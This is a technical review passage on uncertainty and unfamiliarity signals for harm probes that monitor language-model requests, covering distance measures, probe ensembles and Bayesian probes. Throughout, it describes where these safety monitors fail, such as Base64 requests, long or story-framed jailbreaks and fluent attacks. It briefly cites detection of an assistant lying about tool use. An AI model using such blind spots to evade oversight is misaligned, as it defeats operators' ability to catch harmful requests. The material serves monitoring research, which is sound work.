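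- Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage replaces the estimate S with (1 − ρ)S + ρvI, where v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and a formula computes ρ from the data. Fewer examples generally mean a larger ρ.
- A diagonal distance ignores covariances altogether and divides each deviation by its own standard deviation.

Min and colleagues combine the last two. For each layer, they compute a diagonal distance for the change in the last token's activations between that layer and the next. This reduces a request to between 28 and 48 numbers, one per layer. They then compute a second Mahalanobis distance on these numbers, using a shrunken covariance that 200 examples are enough to estimate, and use the result as the final signal.

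Vectors of very different lengths also violate the Gaussian assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) rescaled every vector to length 1 before fitting and got consistently better detection across 44 image models. *MahaVar* (2026) later reported that rescaling raised average AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images from 0.669 to 0.828. Without rescaling, Mahalanobis distance did worse than the classifier's plain confidence, which reached 0.787. Poor results for Mahalanobis distance may therefore reflect how researchers applied it.

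The last step is to set a threshold, for example at the 99th percentile of distances for familiar requests. Those requests should be left out of the fit, because fitted examples pull the mean and covariance towards themselves, which makes their distances too small. With fewer examples than activations and no shrinkage, all the fitted examples usually lie at exactly the same distance, however unusual some of them are. Min and colleagues had no examples to spare, so they refitted the final covariance 200 times, each time leaving out one example and measuring its distance. They aimed to flag 10% of clean inputs, but the average rate in their backdoor tests was between 12% and 16%.

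### One Gaussian per class, and distance relative to the whole

A single Gaussian fitted to training data with two classes has to cover both. For AdaptiveGuard, a guard model fine-tuned from the 137-million-parameter GPT-2, Yang and colleagues instead used one mean for safe prompts and another for unsafe ones, with a shared covariance. They measured each prompt's distance to the nearer mean, so a plainly harmful prompt can still count as familiar. The training set held 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts.

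The researchers tested the signal on 954 familiar prompts and 1,050 jailbreaks made by applying ten attack methods to harmful prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 96.1%. The three other signals they tried had lower F1 scores. Those signals used the classifier's outputs, a likelihood ratio and the variance of several predictions.

The test was probably easier than live traffic would be. Training had included 17,176 other jailbreak prompts, with an extra loss that pushed them apart from ordinary ones, so this general kind of attack was not new. Length may also explain part of the result, because all the ordinary training prompts were shorter than 100 characters, while many jailbreaks wrap a request in a long template. The figures also imply about 33 false flags, or 3.5% of the familiar prompts, compared with the 1% expected from a threshold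 at the 99th percentile of the training distances.

AdaptiveGuard then trains on the prompts it flags. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against a new attack. In that experiment, every flagged prompt was a real jailbreak, but an operator could not assume this.

Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance to remove the irrelevant directions that swamp the ordinary kind. They fit a Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance, and one more to all the training data without regard to class. The signal is the smallest value over the classes k of

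D_k(x)² − D_all(x)²

A direction in which the classes do not differ contributes about equally to both terms, so it cancels out. Up to constants, the relative distance is a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the data as a whole. On CLINC, a set of questions to a virtual assistant, using the relative distance raised AUROC for detecting unfamiliar questions from 0.755 to 0.920 with a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, the plain distance scored 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning had already removed the irrelevant features.

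With only two classes, relative distance cancels too much to suit harm probes, even though they read models that are not fine-tuned for the task. In the running example, the Gaussian for all the data has mean (0.5, 0) and variances 0.5 and 1. The relative value is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the ordinary request and 100 − 100.5 = −0.5 for the strange one. In general, with two classes and a shared covariance, relative distance depends on x only through w·x, where w is the weight vector that the fitted Gaussians imply. It therefore has the same blind spot as a linear probe. With 100 classes, up to 99 directions remain, which explains how the method can work elsewhere. An operator could recover some of these directions by dividing the training requests into topics and fitting a mean to each.

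### Nearest neighbours and perplexity

A single Gaussian poorly describes data that form separate clusters. Suppose half the training requests lie around (−5, 0) and half around (5, 0), each with variance 1 in both directions. The Gaussian's mean is (0, 0), so an input there gets a distance of 0 although there are almost no examples nearby. A nearest-neighbour signal avoids this mistake. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) applies a version to skin-lesion classifiers that uses the straight-line distance to the k-th closest training example of any class. A related measure, the local outlier factor, compares how sparse the data are around an input with how sparse they are around its neighbours.

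*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off for image classifiers. Mahalanobis distance needs only a fixed summary of the training data, but it treats the data as elliptical. Nearest-neighbour distance works with data of any shape, but the operator has to store and search the training examples. Storing 100,000 vectors of 4,096 activations takes about 410 million numbers, compared with 17 million for a covariance matrix. Straight-line distance also weights all directions equally unless the operator rescales them first.

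Perplexity measures unfamiliarity from the text instead of the activations. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict safe conversations, then measured how badly it predicted new ones. For n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token given the tokens before it))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Averaging over tokens dilutes short anomalies, as it does for a probe's score. If 980 tokens of a 1,000-token conversation have a probability of 1 in 10 and the other 20 have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is only 11.5. Feng and colleagues saw this dilution in practice. Perplexity helped with flattering replies, which contained many surprising words, but did little for conversations in which an assistant lied about using a software tool, because only a few words were surprising. Perplexity is also unlikely to detect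 an attack written in fluent, ordinary prose.

### Detectors built only from safe prompts

Ganguly and colleagues argue that developers should describe safe use and flag whatever departs from it, since a list of known harms will always be incomplete. Their system, Trust The Typical, uses about 40,000 instructions from Alpaca, Dolly and a similar collection, OpenAssistant. It represents each prompt with three text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors, and doesn't read the monitored model's activations. For each embedding model it computes four neighbourhood statistics:

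- whether the prompt falls inside a ball around any safe example, where each ball reaches to that example's k-th nearest safe neighbour;
- how many of those balls contain it, as a fraction;
- what share of the safe examples falls inside a ball around the prompt itself, which reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test;
- whether any safe example falls inside that ball.

A density model fitted to safe prompts (a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine) combines these twelve numbers into one signal. The last two statistics depend on the other prompts in the test batch. Near-identical attacks tested together would have very small balls with no safe examples inside, but a single attack in ordinary traffic might not.

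The researchers tested the system on harmful text from many datasets, always using held-out prompts from their safe collection as the harmless class. The false positive rates below are for a threshold that catches 95% of the harmful text.

| Harmful text | AUROC, mixture | AUROC, one-class | False positive rate, mixture | False positive rate, one-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
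| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 15.8% | 17.3% |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 78.5% | 87.6% |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 81.4% | 87.6% |

The system's best results come from text that least resembles an instruction. OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector that only separated tweets from instructions would do equally well. The system's nearly constant AUROC across 14 languages has the same problem, because the harmful text changed language while the safe prompts stayed the same. On HarmBench, whose prompts look more like ordinary requests, a one-billion-parameter LlamaGuard did better than the system, with an AUROC of 0.889 and a false positive rate of 36%.

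Two further tests help show whether the system detects meaning or style. It reached 0.98 against HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking study questions, so disguising the request did not defeat it. But it fell to about 0.5 on hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired replies in which people marked the one they preferred. The preferred replies served as the safe examples, but many contained toxic language. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the approach depends on clean reference data. The result also shows that when both classes come from the same source and differ little in wording, they may not differ in typicality.

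Comparisons with simpler distances gave mixed results. On toxic text, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.944 and straight-line distance 0.733, which supports taking the shape of the safe data into account. But a Gaussian mixture fitted directly to one model's embeddings scored 0.274 on AdvBench, meaning it usually ranked harmful prompts as more familiar than safe ones, possibly because AdvBench prompts resemble one another and lie nearer the centre than a typical safe prompt does.

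LatentBiopsy, from Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, can flag inputs that are atypical in either direction. It does read a language model's activations, at the last token of one layer, and its reference set is just 200 Alpaca prompts. The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the first principal component c of the safe activations, with length 1.
2. For each prompt, compute the angle θ = arccos(x·c / |x|) between its activations and c.
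3. Fit a one-dimensional Gaussian to the safe angles and use −log p(θ) as the signal.

The angle ignores the length of the vector, which grows from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to meaning. Because the Gaussian is symmetric, unusually small angles count as much as unusually large ones. In the experiments, harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in Qwen3.5-0.8B and smaller angles in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

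Llorente-Saguer tested three variants of each model on 520 AdvBench prompts and 520 new Alpaca prompts. Across the variants, AUROC ranged from 0.937 to 0.964, and catching 90% of the harmful prompts meant flagging roughly 7% to 13% of the safe ones. The signal also separated AdvBench perfectly from 250 alarming but harmless questions in XSTest. Removing a model's ability to refuse requests hardly affected detection, so the signal doesn't depend on the mechanism that produces refusals. Using more principal components made the results worse.

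These numbers probably overstate how well the method detects harm. In one model, the angles of AdvBench prompts had a standard deviation of 0.034 radians, compared with 0.272 for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer attributes this to the narrow template that AdvBench prompts share, which gives them nearly identical last-token activations. AdvBench prompts are commands, mostly without a full stop, and XSTest prompts are questions, so the last token could separate the two sets without any information about harm. Llorente-Saguer also chose the layer by its performance on the harmful test prompts, though the results varied by less than 0.08 across layers. The method has no rule for setting a threshold, and the experiments covered only two very small models from one developer.

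### How the reference set changes the meaning

In the running example, the typical harmful request lies at distance 2 from the benign mean and 0 from the harmful mean. It is somewhat unusual if the reference set contains only benign requests and entirely familiar if the set contains both classes. The same distance formula therefore tends to detect harm when the reference set is benign only, and detects unfamiliarity when it includes both classes.

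Min and colleagues give direct evidence that distance from benign data responds to harm. Their monitor measures an input's distance from a reference set of 200 clean instructions. Besides jailbreaks, they tested it on 100 harmful requests in plain wording, with no attack added. It flagged 27% of these on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. A harm probe's training set contains plain harmful requests, so a monitor that flags 92% of them is not measuring whether an input resembles that training data.

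Researchers often describe distance from benign data as a test of familiarity. Feng and colleagues fitted their Gaussian only to safe conversations, although the guard model they used with it was also trained on unsafe ones. Their method can therefore treat an unsafe conversation as unfamiliar even when it closely resembles the guard model's training data. Trust The Typical and LatentBiopsy define harmful prompts as the unfamiliar class. Their results are useful evidence that a second harm detector can work without training on harmful examples, but not that distance reveals when a probe's score is wrong.

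The difference matters most for requests that the probe flags. Suppose a request closely resembles hundreds of harmful training examples and scores 0.99. It is far from the benign data, so an operator who defers based on that distance will defer some of the probe's best-supported decisions. For a request that scores 0.02, a large distance from the benign data is a good reason to defer, whether the request is novel or the probe has missed harm. The operator will also defer on novel requests that are harmless.

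The reference set should contain all the probe's training examples, harmful and harmless, as in AdaptiveGuard, so that distance from it measures how unlike the training data an input is. Recent live traffic needs no labels, but it can include kinds of input the probe was never trained on. For example, if a service starts to receive many requests in Japanese and the operator adds them to the reference set, new Japanese requests will be close to that set even though the probe has no training examples in Japanese.

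A fourth choice is to compare an input with examples on which the same decision was correct. *SECURE-AI* (2026) does this for a classifier that detects coughs in audio recordings, using coughs that the classifier correctly detected in validation data as the reference set. Among new recordings that the classifier labelled as coughs, distance from this set separated false detections from true ones with an AUROC of 0.86. Recordings that it labelled as something else were more likely to be missed coughs if they were unusually close to the set. Distance here helps identify errors, which is what the operator of a harm probe wants it to do.

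Harmful requests may be harder to summarise than coughs are. When Llorente-Saguer fitted the angular score to harmful prompts instead of safe ones, new harmful prompts scored as further from the harmful reference than safe prompts did. Reversing the sign restored an AUROC of about 0.95, but an operator would need labelled examples to know the sign was wrong.

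## The view that disagreement among probes shows it

An operator can also train several harm probes for the same task and compare their scores on each request. The argument for this is that training data rarely determine a single classifier. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call data underspecified when several classifiers fit them equally well but give different answers elsewhere. They cite a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung have already been treated with a thin drain. A classifier that detects the collapse and one that detects the drain both do well on this set, and they differ only on untreated patients. The training data determine the answer for a new input when all the classifiers that fit them agree on it. Otherwise, the answer depends on which classifier training happened to produce.

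In principle, disagreement among probes tracks their errors more closely than distance does. Good probes will still agree on a request that is far from the training data in ways unrelated to harm, but they can disagree on one that looks familiar. For example, if instructional phrasing and harmful content always occur together in the training data, a probe that relies on the phrasing and a probe that relies on the content would both fit it, but they would give opposite answers to "How to make a bread".

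Disagreement among probes also takes little compute to measure. Five linear probes on 4,096 activations need about 20,000 multiplications per request, which is trivial next to the language model itself. With an ensemble of guard models, the most compute-intensive part of monitoring runs once per model. Feng and colleagues tried such an ensemble as a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but the gains they emphasise came from distance and perplexity.

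### Variance, maximum and entropy

Suppose K probes give a request the scores p₁ to p_K, with mean p̄. Three signals are common:

- The variance of the scores is (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)².
- The maximum score is high if even one probe considers the request harmful. It is also high when all of them do, so it measures caution more than disagreement.
- The entropy difference is H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). H is zero for a score of 0 or 1 and reaches its peak of 0.69 at 0.5.

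The entropy difference estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part of the total uncertainty due to lack of training data. It equals H(p̄), the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, minus the mean entropy of the individual probes, which reflects ambiguity in the input.

In the running example, suppose five probes all have a first weight of 4 and a constant of −2, but their second weights are −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. With one or two hundred training requests, chance alone could produce differences of this size.

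| Input | Activations | Five scores | Variance | Maximum | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | (0, 0) | all 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Borderline request | (0.5, 0) | all 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Strange request | (0, 10) | 0.007, 0.05, 0.12, 0.27, 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Strange request, further along w | (3, 10) | all above 0.999 | almost 0 | above 0.999 | almost 0 |

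The probe with a second weight of zero cannot distinguish the ordinary request from the strange one at (0, 10), but the five probes together can. The borderline request produces no disagreement, because all five probes give it the same ambiguous score. An operator who wants to defer borderline requests still needs the score.

Comparing scores can miss an unfamiliar input, as the last row shows. The five values of w·x + b at (3, 10) range from 7 to 14, but the sigmoid maps them all to nearly 1. The variance of w·x + b is 5.4 at both strange requests. The disagreement at (3, 10) doesn't matter if the operator only cares whether the second weight could change the decision, because there it could not. To detect unfamiliar inputs, though, the operator should measure the spread before applying the sigmoid.

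### When all the probes agree on an unfamiliar input

The example works only because the second activation varied in the training data. If it had been exactly 0 in every training request, the second weight would have had no effect on any training score. Developers usually add an L2 penalty to the training loss, a multiple of |w|² that keeps the weights small. With this penalty, any nonzero second weight would only increase the loss, so all five probes would end up with a second weight of zero. They would all give a score of 0.12 at both (0, 10) and (0, 1000).

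This affects most directions when training sets are small. A training set of 200 examples leaves 3,897 of 4,096 directions unexplored, and every L2-penalised linear probe has zero weight in each of them. More data reduces that number, but a feature that never occurs in training can stay unused however large the set is. If no training request contains Base64, the direction that best distinguishes Base64 from English may have no influence on any of the probes. The probes can then all agree on a Base64 request, even though it is the kind of unfamiliar input the operator wants to detect.

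*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes the same failure in agents that learn from rewards. An ensemble trained on resampled data gets its uncertainty only from the variation in those data. If an agent has received only rewards of zero, every member may predict zero even in places the agent has never visited, so the ensemble gives it no reason to explore them.

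Probes can also agree because they all learned the same shortcut. Suppose one activation is 3 when a request has instructional phrasing and another is 1 when it has harmful content, both are otherwise 0, and in training the two always occur together. Many pairs of weights give harmful requests the same value of w·x. The L2 penalty selects the smallest pair, which for w·x = 4 is (1.2, 0.4). "How to make a bread" has activations (3, 0), so with b = −2 every probe trained this way falsely flags it with a score of 0.83.

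### Seeds, resampling, layers and architectures

How much disagreement within an ensemble can reveal depends on what makes its members differ. Changing the random seed is the least effective way to vary linear probes. The cross-entropy loss with an L2 penalty has a single minimum, so probes trained to convergence reach the same weights wherever they start. The seed matters if training stops early or if there is no penalty. Without a penalty, ordinary gradient descent moves w only along combinations of the training vectors, so the component of w orthogonal to all of them keeps its random starting value. The seed makes more difference for probes built from small neural networks, because their loss has many minima.

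Resampling, also called bootstrapping, trains each probe on n examples drawn with replacement from the original n. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples. The resulting probes differ most where a few examples determine the weights, which is useful. But no resample can contain variation that the full set lacks, so resampling adds no disagreement along directions that the training data leaves unused.

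Probes on different layers read different vectors, so a feature that is constant at one layer may vary at another. Their disagreement is harder to interpret because one layer may support a worse probe, so an operator would have to compare disagreement on a new request with the usual level on familiar requests. Probes on different layers can also agree when they are all wrong, and the probes in *False Sense of Security* did poorly on unseen datasets at the first, middle and last layers.

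Comparing probes with different architectures can expose failures caused by a probe's design. In Google's tests for Gemini, the redesigned probe caught nearly all the long attacks that the token-averaging probe missed. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 96% of long attacks, enough to alert an operator who did not yet know which design was better. But each missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and disagreement cannot reveal any misses they shared.

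Adding probes does not guarantee good error detection either. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) evaluated probes that estimate whether factual claims in generated text are correct. In one experiment, ensembles of these probes had an average AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.63 on unfamiliar topics. The probes ran on a different language model from the one that wrote the text, which probably made the task harder, and they were assessing factual accuracy rather than harm.

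### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee and colleagues argue that ordinary ensembles lack diversity because their members share a bias towards simple solutions. Their method, DivDis, trains several classifiers, or heads, on top of one shared network. Each head must classify the labelled training data correctly. The method also minimises the mutual information between each pair of heads on unlabelled data from the new distribution, so that one head's answer reveals as little as possible about the other's.

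It is better to train the heads to give independent answers on the unlabelled data than opposite ones, because a head that reversed every answer of another would still rely on the same feature. In the phrasing example, heads with weights of (1.33, 0) and (0, 4) both fit the training data, and their answers are independent if phrasing and content vary separately in the unlabelled requests. They score "How to make a bread" at 0.88 and 0.12, whereas every member of the ordinary ensemble gave it 0.83.

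In a simulation with two input features, Lee and colleagues trained 20 linear heads whose boundaries together spanned the whole range consistent with the training data. In a similar task with three features, independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the features, while DivDis heads relied on different ones. A harder test used photographs of birds, with every waterbird in the training set shown over water and every landbird over land. The researchers measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background:

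| Method, with two classifiers | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with a few labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis, best head chosen with a few labels | 82.4% |

Choosing the better member hardly improved the ordinary ensemble's accuracy, which suggests that neither member had learned to recognise the birds independently of the background. However, these figures measure the accuracy of a selected head, not how well disagreement detects errors.

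Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, did examine uncertainty. Their method, D-BAT, trains one classifier normally, then trains a second to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. If the two classifiers give an unlabelled input the scores p₁ and p₂, the second pays a penalty of

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two classifiers give opposite answers if each picks its answer at random according to its score. In the running example, the first probe scores the strange request at 0.12. The penalty is 1.56 if the second probe also scores it at 0.12, and 0.24 if the second probe scores it at 0.88. When the second activation never varies in training, a second weight of 0.4 produces the score of 0.88 without making any training prediction worse, so D-BAT can restore the disagreement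 that the L2 penalty removed.

The researchers trained pairs of networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with the other eight digits as unlabelled data. They then tested the networks on images that blended a zero and a one in varying proportions, including some outside the normal range. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two digits, while D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain far from it. In a second experiment, four-member ensembles learned five categories of photograph and then classified images from another dataset. Ordinary ensembles often gave confidences above 0.9, whereas most D-BAT confidences were below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar photographs was 92% for ordinary ensembles and 91.2% for D-BAT.

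An operator can easily collect unlabelled requests, but the results depend on what those requests contain. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails if telling the labelled data from the unlabelled data is easier than learning a new feature. For example, if all live requests begin with a company's instructions and training requests do not, the second probe can reverse its answer whenever it detects those instructions. It would then disagree with the first probe on every live request, unusual or not. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that neither DivDis nor D-BAT was best in every case, and that the performance of both depended heavily on how often the misleading feature matched the true label in the unlabelled data.

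Harm is also rare in live traffic, which makes DivDis's optional penalty harder to set. The penalty keeps each head's share of positive answers near a chosen value. If the operator copied that value from a training set that is half harmful, the penalty would push every head towards flagging half of live traffic, so the operator would need a rough estimate of the real rate of harm. These experiments used image classifiers and, in one case, a text-inference task, so how well either method works for harm probes is an open question.

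### Bayesian linear probes

A Bayesian linear probe addresses the unanimity failure without unlabelled data. It keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights instead of a single w. The prior here is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ² for each weight, and training narrows it into a posterior distribution. Weights that the data do not constrain stay as uncertain as they were before training.

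The calculation is exact if the label is a number, y = w·x plus noise of variance σ². Put the n training vectors in the rows of a matrix X. The posterior covariance of the weights is

C = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹

and the variance of w·x for a new input is xᵀCx. If all activations are measured from the training mean μ, then XᵀX = nS, where S is the covariance matrix of the training data. Taking out the factor n/σ² gives

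variance = (σ²/n) · (x − μ)ᵀ (S + cI)⁻¹ (x − μ), with c = σ²/(nτ²)

Apart from the factor σ²/n, this is a squared Mahalanobis distance with the constant c added to the variance in every direction, a form of shrinkage. Uncertainty about b adds the same amount for every input. In a direction where the training data don't vary, S contributes nothing, and a deviation of δ adds τ²δ² to the variance. For example, if the second activation was always 0 in training and τ = 0.25, the variance is 6.25 at (0, 10) and 25 at (0, 20).

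The spread of resampled probes differs from the posterior variance. Let t be the information the data provide about one weight, relative to a prior with variance 1. The L2-penalised estimate has variance t/(t + 1)² across training sets, while the posterior variance is 1/(t + 1).

| Information from the data, t | Variance between retrained probes | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |
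| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two measures agree when there is plenty of data. But the retrained probes differ as little with almost no data as they do with plenty, because the penalty keeps the weight near zero in all of them. Low disagreement can therefore mean either that the data determined the weight or that they had almost no effect on it.

Averaging the score over the posterior also pulls it toward 0.5. If w·x + b has mean m and variance v, the averaged score is approximately sigmoid(m/√(1 + πv/8)). For the strange request, m = −2 and v = 6.25, so the score moves from 0.12 to 0.25, and it approaches 0.5 as the input moves further in the same direction. If the input moves along w instead, m and √v eventually grow in proportion, so the averaged score levels off short of 0 or 1, avoiding the near-certainty that Hein and colleagues proved ordinary networks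 reach in the limit. The variance keeps growing, so it is a better signal of unfamiliarity than the averaged score.

The variance formula does not include the labels, so a probe for harm and a probe for politeness trained on the same requests would be equally uncertain about every input. With a sigmoid, the usual approximation weights each training example by s(1 − s), where s is its score, so an example at 0.5 counts about thirteen times as much as one at 0.98. The labels then affect the variance indirectly, through the scores, but the variance still mostly measures distance from the training data. It therefore has the same weaknesses as other distance measures, including a limited ability to catch errors on familiar inputs.

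An ensemble can reproduce the posterior if the penalty pulls each member's weights toward a different target. Osband and colleagues add random noise to the labels and replace the usual penalty on |w|² with one on |w − w̃|², where w̃ is a random draw from the prior. They prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, each trained member is an exact draw from the posterior. If the five draws from the prior have second weights of −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 and the training data never vary in that direction, the trained probes keep those second weights, and their scores at (0, 10) again range from 0.007 to 0.88.

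*Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) analyses a similar method, anchored ensembling, for neural networks, where no exact formula is available. The method recovers the true posterior exactly in some cases, including for weights that the data do not constrain. For a linear probe, the formula is the better choice because a variance estimated from five draws is typically off by about 70%, and one estimated from 100 draws by about 14%.

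Bayesian linear models have so far done little to improve detection of a language model's own errors. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fitted such models to predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, separately for questions answered correctly and incorrectly. They then used the results in another model to predict whether an answer was right. This reached an AUROC of 0.829 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.650 for the probability the language model assigned to its answer. But a model that used the plain activations also reached 0.829, and the Bayesian version did not beat it by more than 0.001 on any of the four language models.

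### Gaussian process probes

A Gaussian process extends the Bayesian approach by putting a probability distribution over functions rather than weights. Its kernel sets how closely the function's values at any two inputs are related. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version for reading concepts from a model's activations and tested it on image models.

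Their kernel appends a 1 to each activation vector and multiplies the cosine of the angle between two such vectors by a constant. In the running example, the cosine between the inputs at (0, 0) and (0, 10) is about 0.1, so a label for the ordinary request barely reduces uncertainty about the strange one. The kernel gives every input the same prior variance, whatever its vector's length, and uncertainty cannot exceed that variance. Moving from (0, 10) to (0, 20) therefore raises uncertainty only slightly. An input at (30, 0) has a cosine of 0.96 with one at (3, 0), so the probe's uncertainty about the first is low if its training data include the second. The ordinary Bayesian linear probe's uncertainty would rise noticeably both from (0, 10) to (0, 20) and from (3, 0) to (30, 0).

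The method measures how much evidence the probe has about an input separately from how ambiguous the label is. The probe gave a 57% probability that an olive is a fruit, in line with people's divided opinions, and had high certainty about that figure. It was also trained on an invented word, "blicket", using pictures of an olive in a martini glass. It then gave a 91% probability that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but with much less certainty.

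The researchers compared Gaussian process probes with ensembles of 100 linear probes trained on resampled data. Both learned concepts in synthetic images of coloured shapes, and the Gaussian process probe needed as few as ten examples for some of them. The researchers then flipped half of the positive labels at random, so the correct probability for positive images was 0.5. The ensemble gave probabilities near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more examples, whereas the Gaussian process probe's confident predictions centred on 0.5. The ensemble was also more certain with two examples than with more, probably because probes trained on resamples of only two examples can't differ much.

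Wang, Ku and colleagues tested detection of unfamiliar inputs by mixing familiar images with images of random noise. They used synthetic shapes and ten tasks with real photographs, such as telling dogs from snakes. The Gaussian process probe's variance performed about as well as the best alternative in each task. However, random noise is very easy to detect and resembles nothing a harm probe is likely to receive. The researchers note that their variance formula closely resembles Mahalanobis distance. They suggest that the distance did worse in their tests because there were fewer examples than activations, a problem that shrinkage can reduce.

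### Ensembles and Gaussian processes on satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) also used images to compare probe ensembles with Gaussian process probes under distribution shift. They trained probes on 16 fixed image models, many of them built for satellite data, and tested them on four classification datasets, adding artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The linear probes' average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, and the probes became overconfident.

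The ensemble averaged the predictions of five linear probes that differed only in their random seeds. The Gaussian process probe used a linear kernel, which makes it close to a Bayesian linear probe. The researchers first tried a more flexible kernel, but its results were unstable. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a probe's confidence and its accuracy.

The ensemble reduced calibration error somewhat under moderate cloud, but most of the error remained. On one image model, Prithvi, it lowered the error by 0.026 at the third level and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. The Gaussian process probe roughly halved the error under severe cloud with similar accuracy, but on clean images its error was about 0.108, three times the linear probe's 0.036.

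This fits the analysis of linear probes, in which seeds add little diversity and a Bayesian probe stays uncertain about unused directions. It is not strong evidence that the Gaussian process detected that the cloudy images were unlike its training data, because a probe that was less confident about every image, clean or cloudy, could show the same pattern. Lehmann and colleagues did not test whether disagreement or posterior variance ranked wrong predictions above right ones. Their deferral experiment used ordinary confidence, and the benefit of deferring the least confident 10% of predictions fell to about zero as the shift grew.

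When images were corrupted, the activations of models built for satellite data changed less than those of general image models, yet the satellite models' probes made more confident errors. If an input changes in a way that matters but its activations hardly move, any signal computed from activations, including distance and disagreement, has little to detect. Still, for about 10% of test images, the probe gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.9 and the activations had moved more than the median amount. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using activations instead of confidence to decide when to defer, which might catch some of these errors. But they measured movement by comparing each corrupted image with its clean original, which an operator would not have.

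## The view that errors should be predicted directly

Unclear scores, large distances and disagreement among probes are all indirect evidence that a decision is wrong. Critics of these signals argue that distance and confidence are unreliable even for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They argue separately that operators should look for wrong decisions, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Accepting both claims leads to using a second model, trained on the classifier's past mistakes, as the signal instead.

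### What distance and confidence measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual methods don't test whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, which is what their users want to know. Distance methods test whether an input's features, the numbers a classifier computes on the way to its answer, lie far from those of the training data. Confidence methods test whether the classifier is unsure which of its known labels to give. The paper's evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, and none of it comes from harm probes.

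Distance can fail when the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes, and an unfamiliar input may not differ from familiar ones in any of those features. In one experiment, a network learned to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy and was then given pictures of dogs. It had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two almost coincided. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

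Distance can also fail when the features do differ, because most directions are irrelevant to the difference and add noise. Li and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance with only 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components, choosing the number that best detected the unfamiliar images. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four networks. But in practice there are no unfamiliar images to guide this choice, and the best number for one dataset did not suit others. The 32 components that helped detect one set of unseen objects made textures, plants and animals harder to detect. This may be why researchers disagree about whether to keep the directions of greatest variance.

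Fitting the familiar data more accurately does not solve the problem. Ranking inputs by the chance that they come from elsewhere requires the ratio

p(x | elsewhere) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example with a single feature, where familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally strange, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking inputs by x itself gives 0.92, but nothing in the familiar data shows that large positive values are the ones to watch for.

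A classifier's confidence does not reliably indicate whether an input is familiar. Photographs that contain several objects make a classifier unsure even though they are familiar, but a network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Li and colleagues make a related objection that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs are still possible. In a Bayesian linear probe, this uncertainty shrinks only along directions in which the training data vary.

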